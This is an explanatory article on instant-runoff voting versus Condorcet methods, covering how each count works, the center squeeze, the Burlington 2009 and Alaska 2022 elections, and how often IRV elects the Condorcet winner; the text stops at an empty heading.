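# Instant-runoff voting versus Condorcet methods: simplicity, explainability and agreement with the Condorcet winner

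## What are instant-runoff and Condorcet voting?

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) and Condorcet methods are rules for filling a single office when voters rank the candidates instead of marking just one. IRV eliminates the weakest candidate in each round until someone has a majority. A Condorcet method, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, compares the candidates two at a time and elects any candidate who beats each of the others. Both can use the same ballots, and they usually produce the same winner. Much of the argument between their supporters concerns the occasional elections in which the winners differ.

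According to the MIT Election Lab, Americans mostly call IRV "ranked-choice voting" (RCV), Australians call it "preferential voting" and the British call it "the alternative vote". The American name is the least exact, because Condorcet methods also use ranked choices and some American cities use the name for a rule that elects several council members at once.

### The instant-runoff count

On a ranked ballot the voter marks a first choice, a second choice and so on, often by filling in bubbles on a grid. The IRV count then runs as follows:

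1. Election officials credit each ballot to its first choice. If one candidate has more than half of the ballots, that candidate wins and the count is over.
2. If nobody does, they drop the candidate with the fewest ballots.
3. They move each of that candidate's ballots to the highest-ranked candidate on it who is still in the race.
4. They add up the totals again and return to step 2, until one candidate has more than half of the ballots still in play.

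Some instant-runoff elections end at the first step because one candidate has a majority of first choices. Percival (2026) reports in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* that Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won Alaska's governorship in November 2026 with 50.81% of first choices in the November 13 tally, so second choices did not affect the result.

An example from Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, a primer by an election lawyer and an economist, needs the later steps. Three candidates are running, and the voters fall into three groups:

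| | 45% of voters | 25% of voters | 30% of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Purple | Blue |
| Second choice | Purple | Red | Purple |
| Third choice | Blue | Blue | Red |

Red and Blue stand at opposite ends of a political spectrum, with Purple between them. Under plurality voting, the usual American rule, the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority, so Red would win with 45%. Under IRV, Red's 45% falls short of a majority, so Purple, who has the fewest first choices, is eliminated. All of Purple's ballots list Red next, so Red wins with 70% to Blue's 30%.

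### The Condorcet count and the pairwise table

A Condorcet count has no rounds. A ballot that ranks Red first, Purple second and Blue third counts as one vote for Red over Purple, one for Red over Blue and one for Purple over Blue. Three candidates make three pairs; *n* candidates make *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so a field of ten makes 45. Officials add up these votes in a pairwise table, where each row gives the percentage of voters who prefer that row's candidate to the candidate at the head of the column:

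| | over Red | over Purple | over Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | – | 45 | 70 |
| **Purple** | 55 | – | 70 |
| **Blue** | 30 | 30 | – |

Purple beats Red by 55 to 45 because the 25% who put Purple first and the 30% who put Blue first and Purple second all prefer Purple to Red, while only the first group, with 45%, prefers Red. Purple beats Blue by 70 to 30 because the first two groups both prefer Purple. This makes Purple the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head. A Condorcet method is any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, so every Condorcet method elects Purple here.

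Red beats Blue 70 to 30 both in this table and in the last round of the IRV count. Once two candidates remain, each ballot goes to whichever of them it ranks higher, so the final IRV round is a head-to-head comparison. The IRV count never compares Red with Purple head to head because Purple has already been eliminated. Political scientists call this kind of early elimination of a compromise candidate a center squeeze. As Foley and Maskin note, a candidate with a majority of first choices wins under plurality voting, IRV and Condorcet methods alike, so IRV and Condorcet methods cannot disagree in that case.

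A Condorcet winner may not exist, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. Every Condorcet method needs a completion rule to pick a winner in that case.

### Ballots that leave candidates out

Voters often rank only some of the candidates, which Alaska, for example, allows. Instant-runoff and Condorcet counts treat these truncated ballots differently.

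Under IRV, a truncated ballot counts like any other until every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated. It is then exhausted and no longer adds to anybody's total. *A big night for ranked choice voting* (Sumpter, 2026) gives the early returns for the chair of the county commission in Multnomah County, Oregon, which first used RCV in November 2026. Shannon Singleton led with 101,878 first choices (47%), ahead of Julia Brim-Edwards with 69,424, Sharon Meieran with 44,860 and write-ins with 591. The count eliminated Meieran and the write-ins together. Of their 45,451 ballots, 13,976 moved to Singleton and 20,706 to Brim-Edwards, which left Singleton ahead by 115,854 to 90,130. The remaining 10,769, about 5% of all the ballots in the race, had no usable ranking for either finalist. Singleton's final total was 56% of the votes counted in the second round and 53% of those counted in the first.

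The difference mattered little in that race, but in a closer one it can decide whether the winner has a majority at all. Buskey, Otis and Hutchinson (2026) write in *Plurality wins in the 2026 midterms* that under RCV "winners need majority support". This is true of the ballots left in the last round, but not always of all ballots cast. For example, Foley and Maskin give rounded percentages for Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. They report that 11% of ballots ranked only the Republican Sarah Palin, 6% only the Republican Nick Begich and 13% only the Democrat Mary Peltola. Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated. Ballots with Begich first and Palin second made up 14% of the total, and those with Begich first and Peltola second made up 8%. After these ballots were transferred, Peltola won with 49% of all ballots to Palin's 45%. The remaining 6% were the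 Begich-only ballots. Although three in ten ballots named a single candidate, only these were exhausted, because Palin and Peltola both reached the final round.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), by the method's inventor, describes a common convention for incomplete ballots in Condorcet counts. It treats a voter as preferring every ranked candidate to every unranked one and as having no preference among the unranked. A Begich-only ballot therefore counts for Begich over Palin and for Begich over Peltola, but does not count in the comparison between Palin and Peltola. Condorcet counts have no rounds, so a ballot cannot run out partway through, but leaving candidates off can still reduce a voter's influence. The 13% who ranked only Peltola would have had no part in the comparison between Palin and Begich, and the two figures for that pair would add up to 87 instead of 100. A voter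 who ranks two of the three candidates loses no influence under either instant-runoff or Condorcet voting, because the candidate left off can only be last.

### From Condorcet to San Francisco

Condorcet worked out the head-to-head principle in the 1780s, starting from a dislike of plurality voting. In an essay of 1785 he wrote, "One should reject the form of election generally adopted" (quoted in English in Barnett's *The French Connection*), though he thought plurality voting could suffice when a candidate had a majority of first choices. The essay also showed that there may be no candidate who beats all the others. He returned to elections in an appendix to *On the Constitution and the Functions of Provincial Assemblies* (1788). He also saw that a count by successive elimination could throw out the candidate whom a majority preferred to each rival.

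William Robert Ware, an architect and professor at MIT, put that elimination count into practical form in the 1870s. He adapted the single transferable vote, a European rule for electing several people from ranked ballots, to elect one person. According to the MIT Election Lab, Harvard College used his rule. In 1893 Queensland held a general election under a shortened version, which eliminated all but two candidates at once. Australia adopted the full rule for its House of Representatives in 1918 and still uses it. The current wave of American adoptions began in San Francisco, which first elected members of its Board of Supervisors by IRV in 2004.

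### Where each rule is in use

Australia uses IRV to elect its House, and India and Ireland use it to elect their presidents. In the United States, according to the MIT Election Lab's June 2026 count, Alaska and Maine use it for statewide races, Hawaii uses it for some special elections, and three counties and 36 cities use it locally. Six more states let military and overseas voters cast IRV ballots in federal runoffs. According to *Ranked choice voting delivers better city elections* (Hutchinson, 2026), more than four million people could rank candidates in November 2026. Sumpter estimates that RCV has grown from ten cities in 2016 to a likely fifty or more cities, counties and states, using a definition broad enough to include Portland, Oregon, which elects three council members per district. Opponents have campaigned to repeal it, most recently in Alaska, where repeal failed in November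 2026 by roughly 53.5% to 46.5%.

Governments, by contrast, have hardly ever used a Condorcet method. *Nanson's voting method* (Gruber, 2025) describes the clearest exception, the small city of Marquette, Michigan. From 1918 to 1933, the city's ordinance prescribed a count that E. J. Nanson, a professor at the University of Melbourne, had devised in 1882. Each ballot gave one point to its first choice, two to its second and three to its third, so lower scores were better. Officials eliminated every candidate with more points than the average, then recalculated the scores of those who remained.

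The Marquette count gives Red 185 points per hundred voters, Purple 175 and Blue 240. Blue is eliminated because its score is above the average of 200, and Purple then beats Red by 55 to 45. A Condorcet winner can never be eliminated in such a count, because fewer than half the voters rank any given rival above that candidate. With three candidates, this keeps the Condorcet winner's score below the average of two points a ballot.

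Marquette still provides little evidence. Only three of its elections, in 1920, 1928 and 1932, had enough candidates to need the count, and in each the leader in first choices won, as would have happened under plurality voting. The city repealed the ordinance in February 1933 amid complaints about difficulty, cost and manipulation. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011) credits the rule to "the State of Michigan", which overstates how widely it was used. Hoag and Hallett, in a 1926 book that Schulze quotes, knew of no city but Marquette that had held public elections this way. Wakefield, also in Michigan, had adopted the system but never used it because of doubts about whether it was constitutional.

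Public uses elsewhere are even smaller. The Spanish town of Silla, with about 20,000 inhabitants, adopted Schulze's method for referendums in 2016, and a few cities, including Turin, have used it on online platforms for public participation.

Universities and private bodies have been more willing to use Condorcet methods. The University of Melbourne used Nanson's rule or its close relative, Baldwin's rule, from 1926 to 1982, and the University of Adelaide has used one of them since 1968. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) treats those two rules as exceptions among Condorcet methods, most of which have not been used in practice, but Schulze's method is another exception. Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, elects its leader by a Condorcet method, and its members adopted Schulze's in 2003 by 144 votes to 16. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia,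 used Schulze's method for three board elections between 2008 and 2011. Schulze, who invented the method, now counts more than 200 organizations that use it, with over four million members in total, including political parties, trade unions and student bodies. Many of these groups use it only through decision software, so his count is better evidence of the method's reach than of how it performs in hard-fought elections.

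### The two camps

FairVote, an American nonprofit, is the leading advocate of IRV. Sumpter, Hutchinson, and Buskey and colleagues all write for the group, and in their November 2026 campaigning they argued mainly against plurality voting. Buskey and colleagues point out that two senators, 17 House members and a governor won that month without a majority, and that third candidates are often "spoilers" who draw votes from the major candidate closest to them. They argue that backup choices let people vote honestly and allow more candidates to run.

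The lawyer Edward Foley and the economist Eric Maskin, who presented the Red, Purple and Blue example, accept most of that complaint and say it applies to IRV too. In their example, both plurality voting and IRV elect Red over a candidate whom 55% of voters prefer. Maskin shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing institutions. Other advocates of Condorcet methods include the economist Nicolaus Tideman, who devised one called ranked pairs, and Robert Bristow-Johnson, who has written about the 2009 IRV election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Supporters of IRV often say that counting by elimination is easier to explain to the public. Condorcet advocates answer that a table of head-to-head results is more transparent and mathematically sounder.

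## How can instant-runoff voting eliminate a candidate who would beat every rival?

In the example of Red, Purple and Blue, IRV elected Red although 55% of voters preferred Purple. Voting theorists call it a Condorcet failure when a Condorcet winner exists but another candidate is elected. Under IRV, this can happen only if the Condorcet winner is eliminated before the final round, because the Condorcet winner would win that head-to-head contest.

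IRV can eliminate such a candidate early because it uses only some of the rankings voters mark. *The Australian Vote* (Morton, 2025), a defense of IRV that draws on long experience of Australian elections, shows that rankings below a finalist don't affect the result. In the example, the finalists are Red and Blue, and all of their voters, 75% of the electorate, rank Purple second. IRV never counts those second choices, but a Condorcet method counts them all, which is why Purple wins under it.

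### Why a third of the first choices is enough

A Condorcet winner C who has more than a third of the first choices cannot lose in this way. Morton proves this using only arithmetic.

1. C's total cannot fall while C is in the race, because a ballot leaves a candidate only when that candidate goes out. C therefore holds more than a third of the ballots in every round.
2. Suppose that three or more candidates remain. C's rivals, at least two of them, share less than two thirds of the ballots, so at least one rival has less than a third. That rival is behind C, and C is not the one to go out.
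3. No rival can end the count early by reaching a majority while C is still in. Every ballot in that majority ranks the rival above C, and fewer ballots remain on the other side, so the rival would beat C head to head. By definition nobody does.
4. C therefore reaches the last two, and wins.

The proof still holds when ballots are truncated, because an exhausted ballot only reduces the votes the rivals have to divide. C also doesn't need to start with more than a third of the votes. It can pass a third through transfers at any point before being eliminated.

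One third is also the lowest share that gives this protection, because a Condorcet winner with slightly less can finish behind two rivals who each have slightly more. Below a third, survival depends on how the other candidates divide the remaining first-choice votes. In a three-way race, for example, a Condorcet winner with 30% is safe if another candidate has 25%.

With four or more candidates, a Condorcet winner may have no first choices. Morton gives an example with four candidates, in which 40% of voters rank them A, C, B, D; 35% rank them B, C, D, A; and 25% rank them D, C, B, A. C is everyone's second choice and beats A by 60 to 40, B by 65 to 35 and D by 75 to 25. IRV eliminates C first for having no first choices, then D, whose ballots transfer to B. B then defeats A by 60 to 40. This cannot happen with three candidates, because if one has no first choices, the other two share all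 the ballots and one of them has a majority unless they tie.

### Why a Condorcet loser cannot win

IRV never elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses head to head against each of the others. To win, a candidate must defeat the other finalist, which a Condorcet loser cannot do. This also holds when the count stops early, because a candidate with a majority of the ballots in play would beat every rival still in the race.

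Plurality voting can elect a candidate whom most voters rank last. If 45% of voters put one candidate first, and the other 55% put that candidate last but split their first choices so that no rival reaches 45%, that candidate wins.

McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, add a qualification about ties. Suppose A has 40% of the first choices, B and C have 30% each, and the supporters of B and C all rank each other's candidate second. A would lose to either of them head-to-head by 60 to 40. If the rules eliminate all candidates tied for last place, A is the only one left and wins. If officials draw lots to eliminate only one, the other receives the eliminated candidate's ballots and beats A. Exact ties are so rare in public elections that this exception matters little in practice.

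The guarantee covers only winning. A Condorcet loser can still reach the final round and take the place of a stronger candidate.

### The center squeeze on a line

Studies of how compromise candidates fare usually place voters and candidates on a line. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2023) uses a line from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right), with voters spread evenly along it. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Suppose there are three candidates, Left at 0.35, Center at 0.50 and Right at 0.66. The boundary between the supporters of two neighboring candidates is halfway between them, so the boundaries here are at 0.425 and 0.58.

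| | Position | First choices | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.35 | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Center | 0.50 | 15.5% | out |
| Right | 0.66 | 42.0% | 49.5% |

Instant-runoff voting eliminates Center first, and Left then narrowly beats Right. But Center would beat either opponent one-on-one, winning 57.5% against Left (every voter to the right of 0.425) and 58% against Right (every voter to the left of 0.58).

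Center is eliminated because it gets few first choices. Its share of them is half the distance between its two neighbors, (0.66 − 0.35)/2 = 0.155, wherever it stands between them. Center would still beat either opponent head-to-head because it stands at the middle voter. Half the electorate lies on each side, so Center gets all of one half and part of the other. Opponents who move inward can therefore reduce Center's first choices almost to nothing without bringing it below 50% against either of them.

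If Left is at a point *c* and Right is at the mirror position 1 − *c*, with Center still at 0.50, Center has 1/2 − *c* of the first choices and each opponent has 1/4 + *c*/2. All three have exactly a third when *c* is 1/6. If the opponents stand farther out than 1/6 and 5/6, Center has more than a third and wins, as the one-third result requires. If they stand closer in, Center has the fewest first choices and is eliminated.

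Tomlinson and colleagues show that when voters are spread evenly along the line, IRV limits how far the winner can be from the center. If at least one candidate is between 1/6 and 5/6, the winner is too, however many candidates run. A squeezed centrist therefore loses to someone in the middle two thirds of the line, as in the example above, where Left wins at 0.35. Plurality voting has no such limit. When voters are evenly spread, Condorcet methods elect whoever is nearest the middle.

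The limit for IRV loosens as more voters hold positions near the ends. In one of the paper's examples, the candidates are at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85. IRV elects the candidate at 0.4 when voters are evenly spread and the one at 0.2 when they are polarized.

*Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) reports that when three candidates are placed on a line, the central one often has the fewest first choices, and so is eliminated first, even when nearest to the median voter. Such models may overstate how common this is in practice because they usually assume that every voter ranks every candidate. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) built simulated electorates from American survey data and found that most of the difference between IRV and Condorcet winners disappeared when some voters left candidates off their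 ballots.

In the example above, Center's 57.5% against Left consists of its own 15.5% and the 42% whose first choice is Right. A ballot that ranks only Right doesn't count in that comparison. To stay ahead of Left's 42.5%, Center needs another 27 points from Right's supporters, so about 64% of them must rank Center second. If fewer do, Left beats Center as well as Right, and IRV has elected the Condorcet winner, even though voters' opinions are the same. Whether a center squeeze has occurred therefore depends on the rankings voters actually marked, and two American elections have left ballot records complete enough to check.

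### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by IRV for the second time in March 2009. Each of the city's three competitive parties ran a candidate: the incumbent Bob Kiss for the Progressives, Andy Montroll for the Democrats and Kurt Wright for the Republicans. Wright led on first choices with 2,951, ahead of Kiss with 2,585, Montroll with 2,063 and an independent, Dan Smith, with 1,306. No one was near a majority, so officials eliminated Smith, the write-ins and a Green candidate with 35 votes, and transferred their ballots.

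*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) reproduces a table of the ballots at this stage, arranged here by how each ballot ranks the three remaining candidates.

| First among the three | Next: Montroll | Next: Kiss | Next: Wright | Neither of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 1,513 | 495 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |
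| Kiss | 2,043 | – | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | – | 1,332 | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |

The official totals for the round (3,294, 2,981 and 2,554) differ from these by at most three ballots. Montroll had the fewest and was eliminated. Kiss then gained 1,332 ballots and Wright gained 767, and Kiss won by 4,314 to 4,064 (officially 4,313 to 4,061).

The same table gives the head-to-head results that IRV left out. Montroll beat Kiss by 4,067 ballots (his own 2,554 plus 1,513 from Wright's supporters who ranked him next) to 3,477 (Kiss's 2,982 plus 495 from Wright's supporters). He beat Wright by 4,597 (his 2,554 plus 2,043 from Kiss's supporters) to 3,668 (Wright's 3,297 plus 371 from Kiss's supporters). *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) uses the city's files and reports figures within four ballots of these. It also finds that Montroll beat Smith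 by 4,570 to 2,997. Montroll was the Condorcet winner, but IRV eliminated him with 28.9% of the ballots. Another 40% ranked him directly behind Kiss or Wright, and those rankings had no effect.

Wright was also a spoiler. Graham-Squire and McCune say that an election has a spoiler effect if removing one or more losing candidates, with the ballots otherwise unchanged, would change the winner. Without Wright, the last two would have been Montroll and Kiss, and Montroll would have won by 590 votes. Every Condorcet failure involves a spoiler effect in this sense, because the Condorcet winner would win if every candidate except that candidate and the IRV winner were removed.

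The 1,513 voters who ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss last had the most reason to be unhappy. By Bristow-Johnson's count, if 371 of them had ranked Montroll first instead, Wright would have been eliminated in third place and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. Supporters of IRV had promised that nobody would need to consider ranking a second choice first to stop their last choice from winning.

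The 1,289 ballots for Wright that ranked neither Montroll nor Kiss may weaken this account. They number more than twice Montroll's lead over Kiss, and those voters may have had a preference they did not record. But at least 940 of them, or 73%, would have had to prefer Kiss to reverse the result, and only a quarter of Wright's supporters who marked a further choice chose Kiss.

Slatky (2010), in *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, an article for FairVote, instead treats the election as an example of IRV working well. Slatky correctly notes that Wright had the most first choices and would presumably have won under plurality voting, although a majority of voters with a preference between the two favored Kiss. Burlington therefore had two spoiler problems. Under plurality voting, Kiss and Montroll would have divided the voters opposed to Wright. IRV solved that problem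 but left Wright dividing the voters opposed to Kiss. Slatky also argues that Montroll had too little core support to deserve the office, which is a separate matter from how the count went.

A year later, in March 2010, Burlington repealed IRV by 3,972 votes to 3,669. People in the city gave reasons other than Montroll's defeat at the time, although critics of IRV often mention the two together. *IRV Repeal Signed Into Law*, in the local weekly *Seven Days*, describes an outcry that IRV had robbed Wright, the candidate who lost to both of the other two. Wright helped to lead the repeal campaign, which had seemed stagnant until the financial troubles of Burlington Telecom became public and turned many voters against Kiss. City Council President Bill Keogh told the Burlington Free Press that repealers were unhappy "that somebody can win with 29 percent of the vote" (Briggs 2010, *Instant runoff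 rejected*). Another campaigner, John Ewing, objected that the system was too complicated.

The ward results are consistent with this. Two conservative wards in the New North End voted for repeal by 2,209 to 1,043, while the other five together voted to keep IRV by 2,626 to 1,763.

The change would not have helped Montroll. The city went back to a rule under which a candidate needed more than 40% to win outright, with a separate runoff between the top two if nobody did. Based on the 2009 first choices, Wright and Kiss would still have met in that runoff. Burlington has since returned to ranked ballots. The Vermont General Assembly's *Election to be by ballot; method of election; runoff elections*, a section of the city's charter last amended in 2023, requires an instant runoff for mayor, city council, school commissioners and ward election officers.

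### Alaska, August 2022

In Alaska's special election for the US House, Mary Peltola defeated Sarah Palin after Nick Begich was eliminated. A fourth candidate, the independent Al Gross, qualified but withdrew. That left only three candidates apart from write-ins, so the whole election fits in one table, again from Graham-Squire and McCune's 2023 paper.

| First choice | Next: Begich | Next: Peltola | Next: Palin | Nobody else | Total |
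|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola (Democrat) | 47,407 | – | 4,647 | 23,733 | 75,787 |
| Palin (Republican) | 34,078 | 3,659 | – | 21,237 | 58,974 |
| Begich (Republican) | – | 15,478 | 27,070 | 11,262 | 53,810 |

Begich finished last by 5,164 ballots. After the transfers, Peltola beat Palin by 91,265 to 86,044, close to the official count of 91,266 to 86,026.

The count never compared Begich and Peltola head to head. In that matchup, Begich has 87,888 votes (53,810 of his own and 34,078 from Palin's ballots) and Peltola has 79,446 (75,787 of her own and 3,659 from Palin's). Begich wins by 8,442 votes, or 52.5% to 47.5% of those who ranked either one. He also beats Palin by 101,217 votes (53,810 of his own and 47,407 from Peltola's ballots) to 63,621 (58,974 of her own and 4,647 from Peltola's), so he was the Condorcet winner.

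The text of the 2023 paper gives a different score, 93,052 to 79,558 for Begich over Peltola, which overstates the margin by about 5,000 votes. The paper appears to have added Palin's 58,974 first choices to the 34,078 instead of Begich's 53,810, since that sum is exactly 93,052. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022), an earlier paper by the same two mathematicians, processes the ballots slightly differently and reports 87,859 to 79,451, in line with the table. Begich wins in all three versions.

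Palin lost head-to-head to both of the others, which made her the Condorcet loser. IRV can never elect a Condorcet loser, but it did let her reach the final round. She was also a spoiler, because removing her from every ballot would change the winner from Peltola to Begich, who beats Peltola by those 8,442 votes.

As in Burlington, the conclusion depends on incomplete ballots, because 21,237 of Palin's supporters ranked nobody else. For Peltola to overtake Begich, at least 14,840 of them, about 70%, would have had to prefer her. Of the Palin voters who marked a second choice, one in ten chose Peltola. A stronger reservation is that the campaign, and perhaps the ballots, would have been different without Palin, so the calculation can only show how the recorded preferences would have combined.

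Whether Begich was a center candidate in policy terms is debatable. Graham-Squire and McCune describe Peltola as the moderate and Palin as the polarizing figure, and they stress that two Republicans were splitting their party's vote in a state that usually sends a Republican to the House. On the ballots, though, Begich was clearly in the middle. If the three candidates stood on a perfect line with him between the others, no voter would rank him last. Only 8,306 ballots (4.4%) put him behind both opponents, compared with 9.8% for Montroll in Burlington, so the Alaska ballots fit the pattern of a center squeeze more closely. The same close race also produced other oddities, including a monotonicity paradox, in which extra support for Peltola could have made her lose.

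Alaskans voted on the same seat again that November, with the same three candidates and a fourth who received less than 2%. Palin again finished about 5,000 first choices ahead of Begich, but Peltola had gained enough support to beat both of them head to head, and she won. Eliminating Begich before Palin had caused a Condorcet failure in August, but it did not in November because Peltola was now the Condorcet winner.

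In Alaska, as in Burlington, the spoiler complained loudly. Palin called the system "crazy," "convoluted," and "confusing", although a Condorcet count would not have elected her either. Opponents of the system, which voters had approved in 2020, put repeal on the ballot in 2024. It failed by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230, after a recount (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office, 2024, *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*). Percival reports complaints from the second repeal campaign, in 2026, about confusing ballots, political gamesmanship and little-known candidates who advance with minimal support, but none about Begich's elimination.

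## How often does instant-runoff voting elect the Condorcet winner?

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) failed to elect the Condorcet winner in Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022, and these elections are well known partly because such failures are rare. Researchers have compared IRV with Condorcet methods in thousands of real contests, and IRV elected the Condorcet winner in nearly all of them. In one careful American count, it did so in 179 of 181 contests. How strong this evidence is depends on which contests belong in the count and how many of them gave IRV a realistic chance of electing someone else.

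To check whether IRV elected the Condorcet winner, a researcher needs the contest's cast vote record, a file of the rankings on every anonymous ballot. The researcher can use it to compare every pair of candidates and see whether any candidate wins all their comparisons and whether IRV elected that person. The round totals that officials announce are often not enough, because they leave out the lower rankings on the finalists' ballots.

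### Two failures in 181 American contests

Graham-Squire and McCune collected the ballots from 182 single-winner contests held between 2004 and 2022. They took files from election offices' websites, requested some that the offices had not posted, and added a few from FairVote's public repository. Most of the contests were for city offices such as mayor or councilor, and a handful were for state and federal office. The contests came from 24 places, but 120 were held in New York (41), San Francisco (32), Minneapolis (26) and Oakland (21).

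The two mathematicians kept only contests in which no candidate had a majority of first choices, since a candidate with a majority wins under both IRV and any Condorcet method. One of the 182 contests they kept, a 2021 Minneapolis council race, had no Condorcet winner. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of the other 181 (1.1%), one in Burlington and one in Alaska.

In this collection, IRV elected the Condorcet winner in all 64 contests from the San Francisco Bay Area cities of San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and San Leandro. If the true failure rate were 1.1%, a run of 64 contests without a failure would still happen about half the time.

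Two failures in 181 contests are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If the contests were independent draws from a large pool in which IRV fails at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be 0.13% to 3.9%, or about one failure in 750 contests to one in 25. At the lower rate, there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or more failures, and at the higher rate, the same chance of two or fewer.

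These contests are not a random sample, so even this range may be too narrow as a guide to other elections. All 41 New York contests were single-party primaries held in 2021, when the city first used ranked ballots for them. Both failures came from general electorates choosing among candidates of different parties. IRV failed in two of the 15 contests from Alaska and Burlington. That does not establish a 13% failure rate, because those two places were singled out after the failures were known. It is still a reason for caution in applying a figure based largely on city elections and party primaries to a partisan race for governor or Congress.

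### Why the denominator matters

The same two failures can yield very different percentages depending on which contests are counted. A Condorcet failure cannot occur when a contest has only two candidates or when someone wins a majority of first choices, so including such contests raises IRV's success rate.

Many IRV contests end with a first-round majority. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 American contests had done so by the time they wrote, and adding 100 to their total would cut the failure rate from 1.1% to 0.7%. *Data on RCV*, a research summary by the advocacy group FairVote, covers 400 single-winner races between 2004 and 2024 that had at least three candidates and full ballot data. Only a little over 200 of them needed more than one round.

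New York City's June 2025 primaries show the same shrinkage within a single election. *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries* (Hutchinson and Mohamud, 2025), published by FairVote, reports that the city held 38 contests. Twenty had three or more candidates, and 14 of those went past the first round. Even if IRV elected the Condorcet winner in all 38, only those 14 would have tested the method.

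Todd and Volić (2026) use a larger American collection of 538 elections in *BallotRank*, which proposes a new Condorcet method and tests it on existing ballots. Of these elections, 510 were for public office and 28 were for officers of the American Psychological Association. All but two had a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić discuss two cases in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner, again Burlington and Alaska. Their data come from FairVote's repository. FairVote has complete data for only a little over 200 races that went beyond the first round, so more than half of the 510 public contests probably ended in that round.

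The next table compares this count with Graham-Squire and McCune's and with two earlier counts that they describe. Graham-Squire and Zayatz studied 35 contests in 2021, and McCune and McCune studied 147 in 2022. The table leaves out contests without a Condorcet winner.

| Count | Contests | Known failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham-Squire and Zayatz | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
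| McCune and McCune | 146 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.02% to 3.8% |
| Graham-Squire and McCune | 181 | 2 | 1.1% | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| Todd and Volić | 536 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.3% |

The four samples overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. The 182 elections include both smaller samples, and the largest sample draws on many of the same ballot files. The last row gives a minimum, because Todd and Volić do not say that they listed every failure. McCune and Wilson, who examined 401 American elections for a different purpose, mention another American case, a 2021 council election for several seats in Moab, Utah, in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner.

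### Races with three strong candidates

Many elections without a first-round majority are still easy tests for instant-runoff voting. If the leader has 48% of first choices, the runner-up has 40% and a few minor candidates share the rest, the count goes to further rounds, but there is little risk that the Condorcet winner will lose. Races in which three candidates have substantial support are a harder test, because a Condorcet winner who reaches the final three can lose only by placing third in that round.

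The ballots show whether IRV, with three candidates left, is about to eliminate one who would beat each of the other two head to head. The third-placed candidate beats the leader if the runner-up's supporters prefer the third to the leader by more votes than the leader is ahead of the third. The third also beats the runner-up if the leader's supporters prefer the third to the runner-up by more votes than the runner-up is ahead of the third.

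Graham-Squire and McCune publish the ballots for five close races, reduced to the last three candidates. Below, "gap" is the number of ballots the third candidate had to make up, and "lead" is that candidate's net advantage in the lower rankings of the relevant voters.

| Race | Third candidate | Gap to leader | Lead among runner-up's voters | Gap to runner-up | Lead among leader's voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
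| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Montroll, 28.9% | 743 | 1,672 | 428 | 1,018 |
| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | Begich, 28.5% | 21,977 | 30,419 | 5,164 | 42,760 |
| Pierce County executive, Washington, 2008 | Goings, 26.9% | 41,273 | 47,172 | 14,791 | 286 |
| San Francisco supervisor, District 7, 2020 | Nguyen, 29.6% | 3,264 | 1,658 | 797 | −1,921 |
| Minneapolis council, Ward 2, 2021 | Gordon, 31.4% | 436 | 211 | 79 | 152 |

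Montroll and Begich would each have beaten both of their opponents head-to-head. Goings would have beaten the leader, Bunney, but not the runner-up, McCarthy, who won under IRV and was the Condorcet winner. Nguyen would have lost to both opponents. In Minneapolis, each of the three candidates beat one opponent head-to-head and lost to the other, so there was no Condorcet winner.

Of the four races here that had a Condorcet winner, IRV elected that candidate in two. This sample overstates how often IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner, because Graham-Squire and McCune single out these races for showing some anomaly. A fair rate would count every close three-way contest, including those without anomalies, but their figure of 1.1% does not separate these from the other contests. The rate for close three-way races must be higher than 1.1%, since both failures were close three-way races and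 many of the 181 contests were not.

Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) asked how often the choice of counting method decides the winner. Their data, assembled at Temple University, cover 521 single-seat and 27 multi-seat elections in politics and large organizations, plus 77 sets of ballots for Major League Baseball awards. They found that different methods give different results more often the closer an election is to a tie. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a third candidate can make up a small gap more easily.

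In the San Francisco race, a small change in the ballots would have made IRV fail to elect the Condorcet winner. Melgar, the Condorcet winner, reached the final round only because she was 797 ballots ahead of Nguyen. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that if 800 of Engardio's 14,119 supporters had ranked Nguyen first and Engardio second, IRV would have eliminated Melgar and elected Engardio. Melgar would still have been the Condorcet winner, because those 800 ballots ranked her last either way. This change to about 2% of the ballots would have raised the number of failures from two to three, and the failure rate from 1.1% to 1.7%.

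### Two recent races

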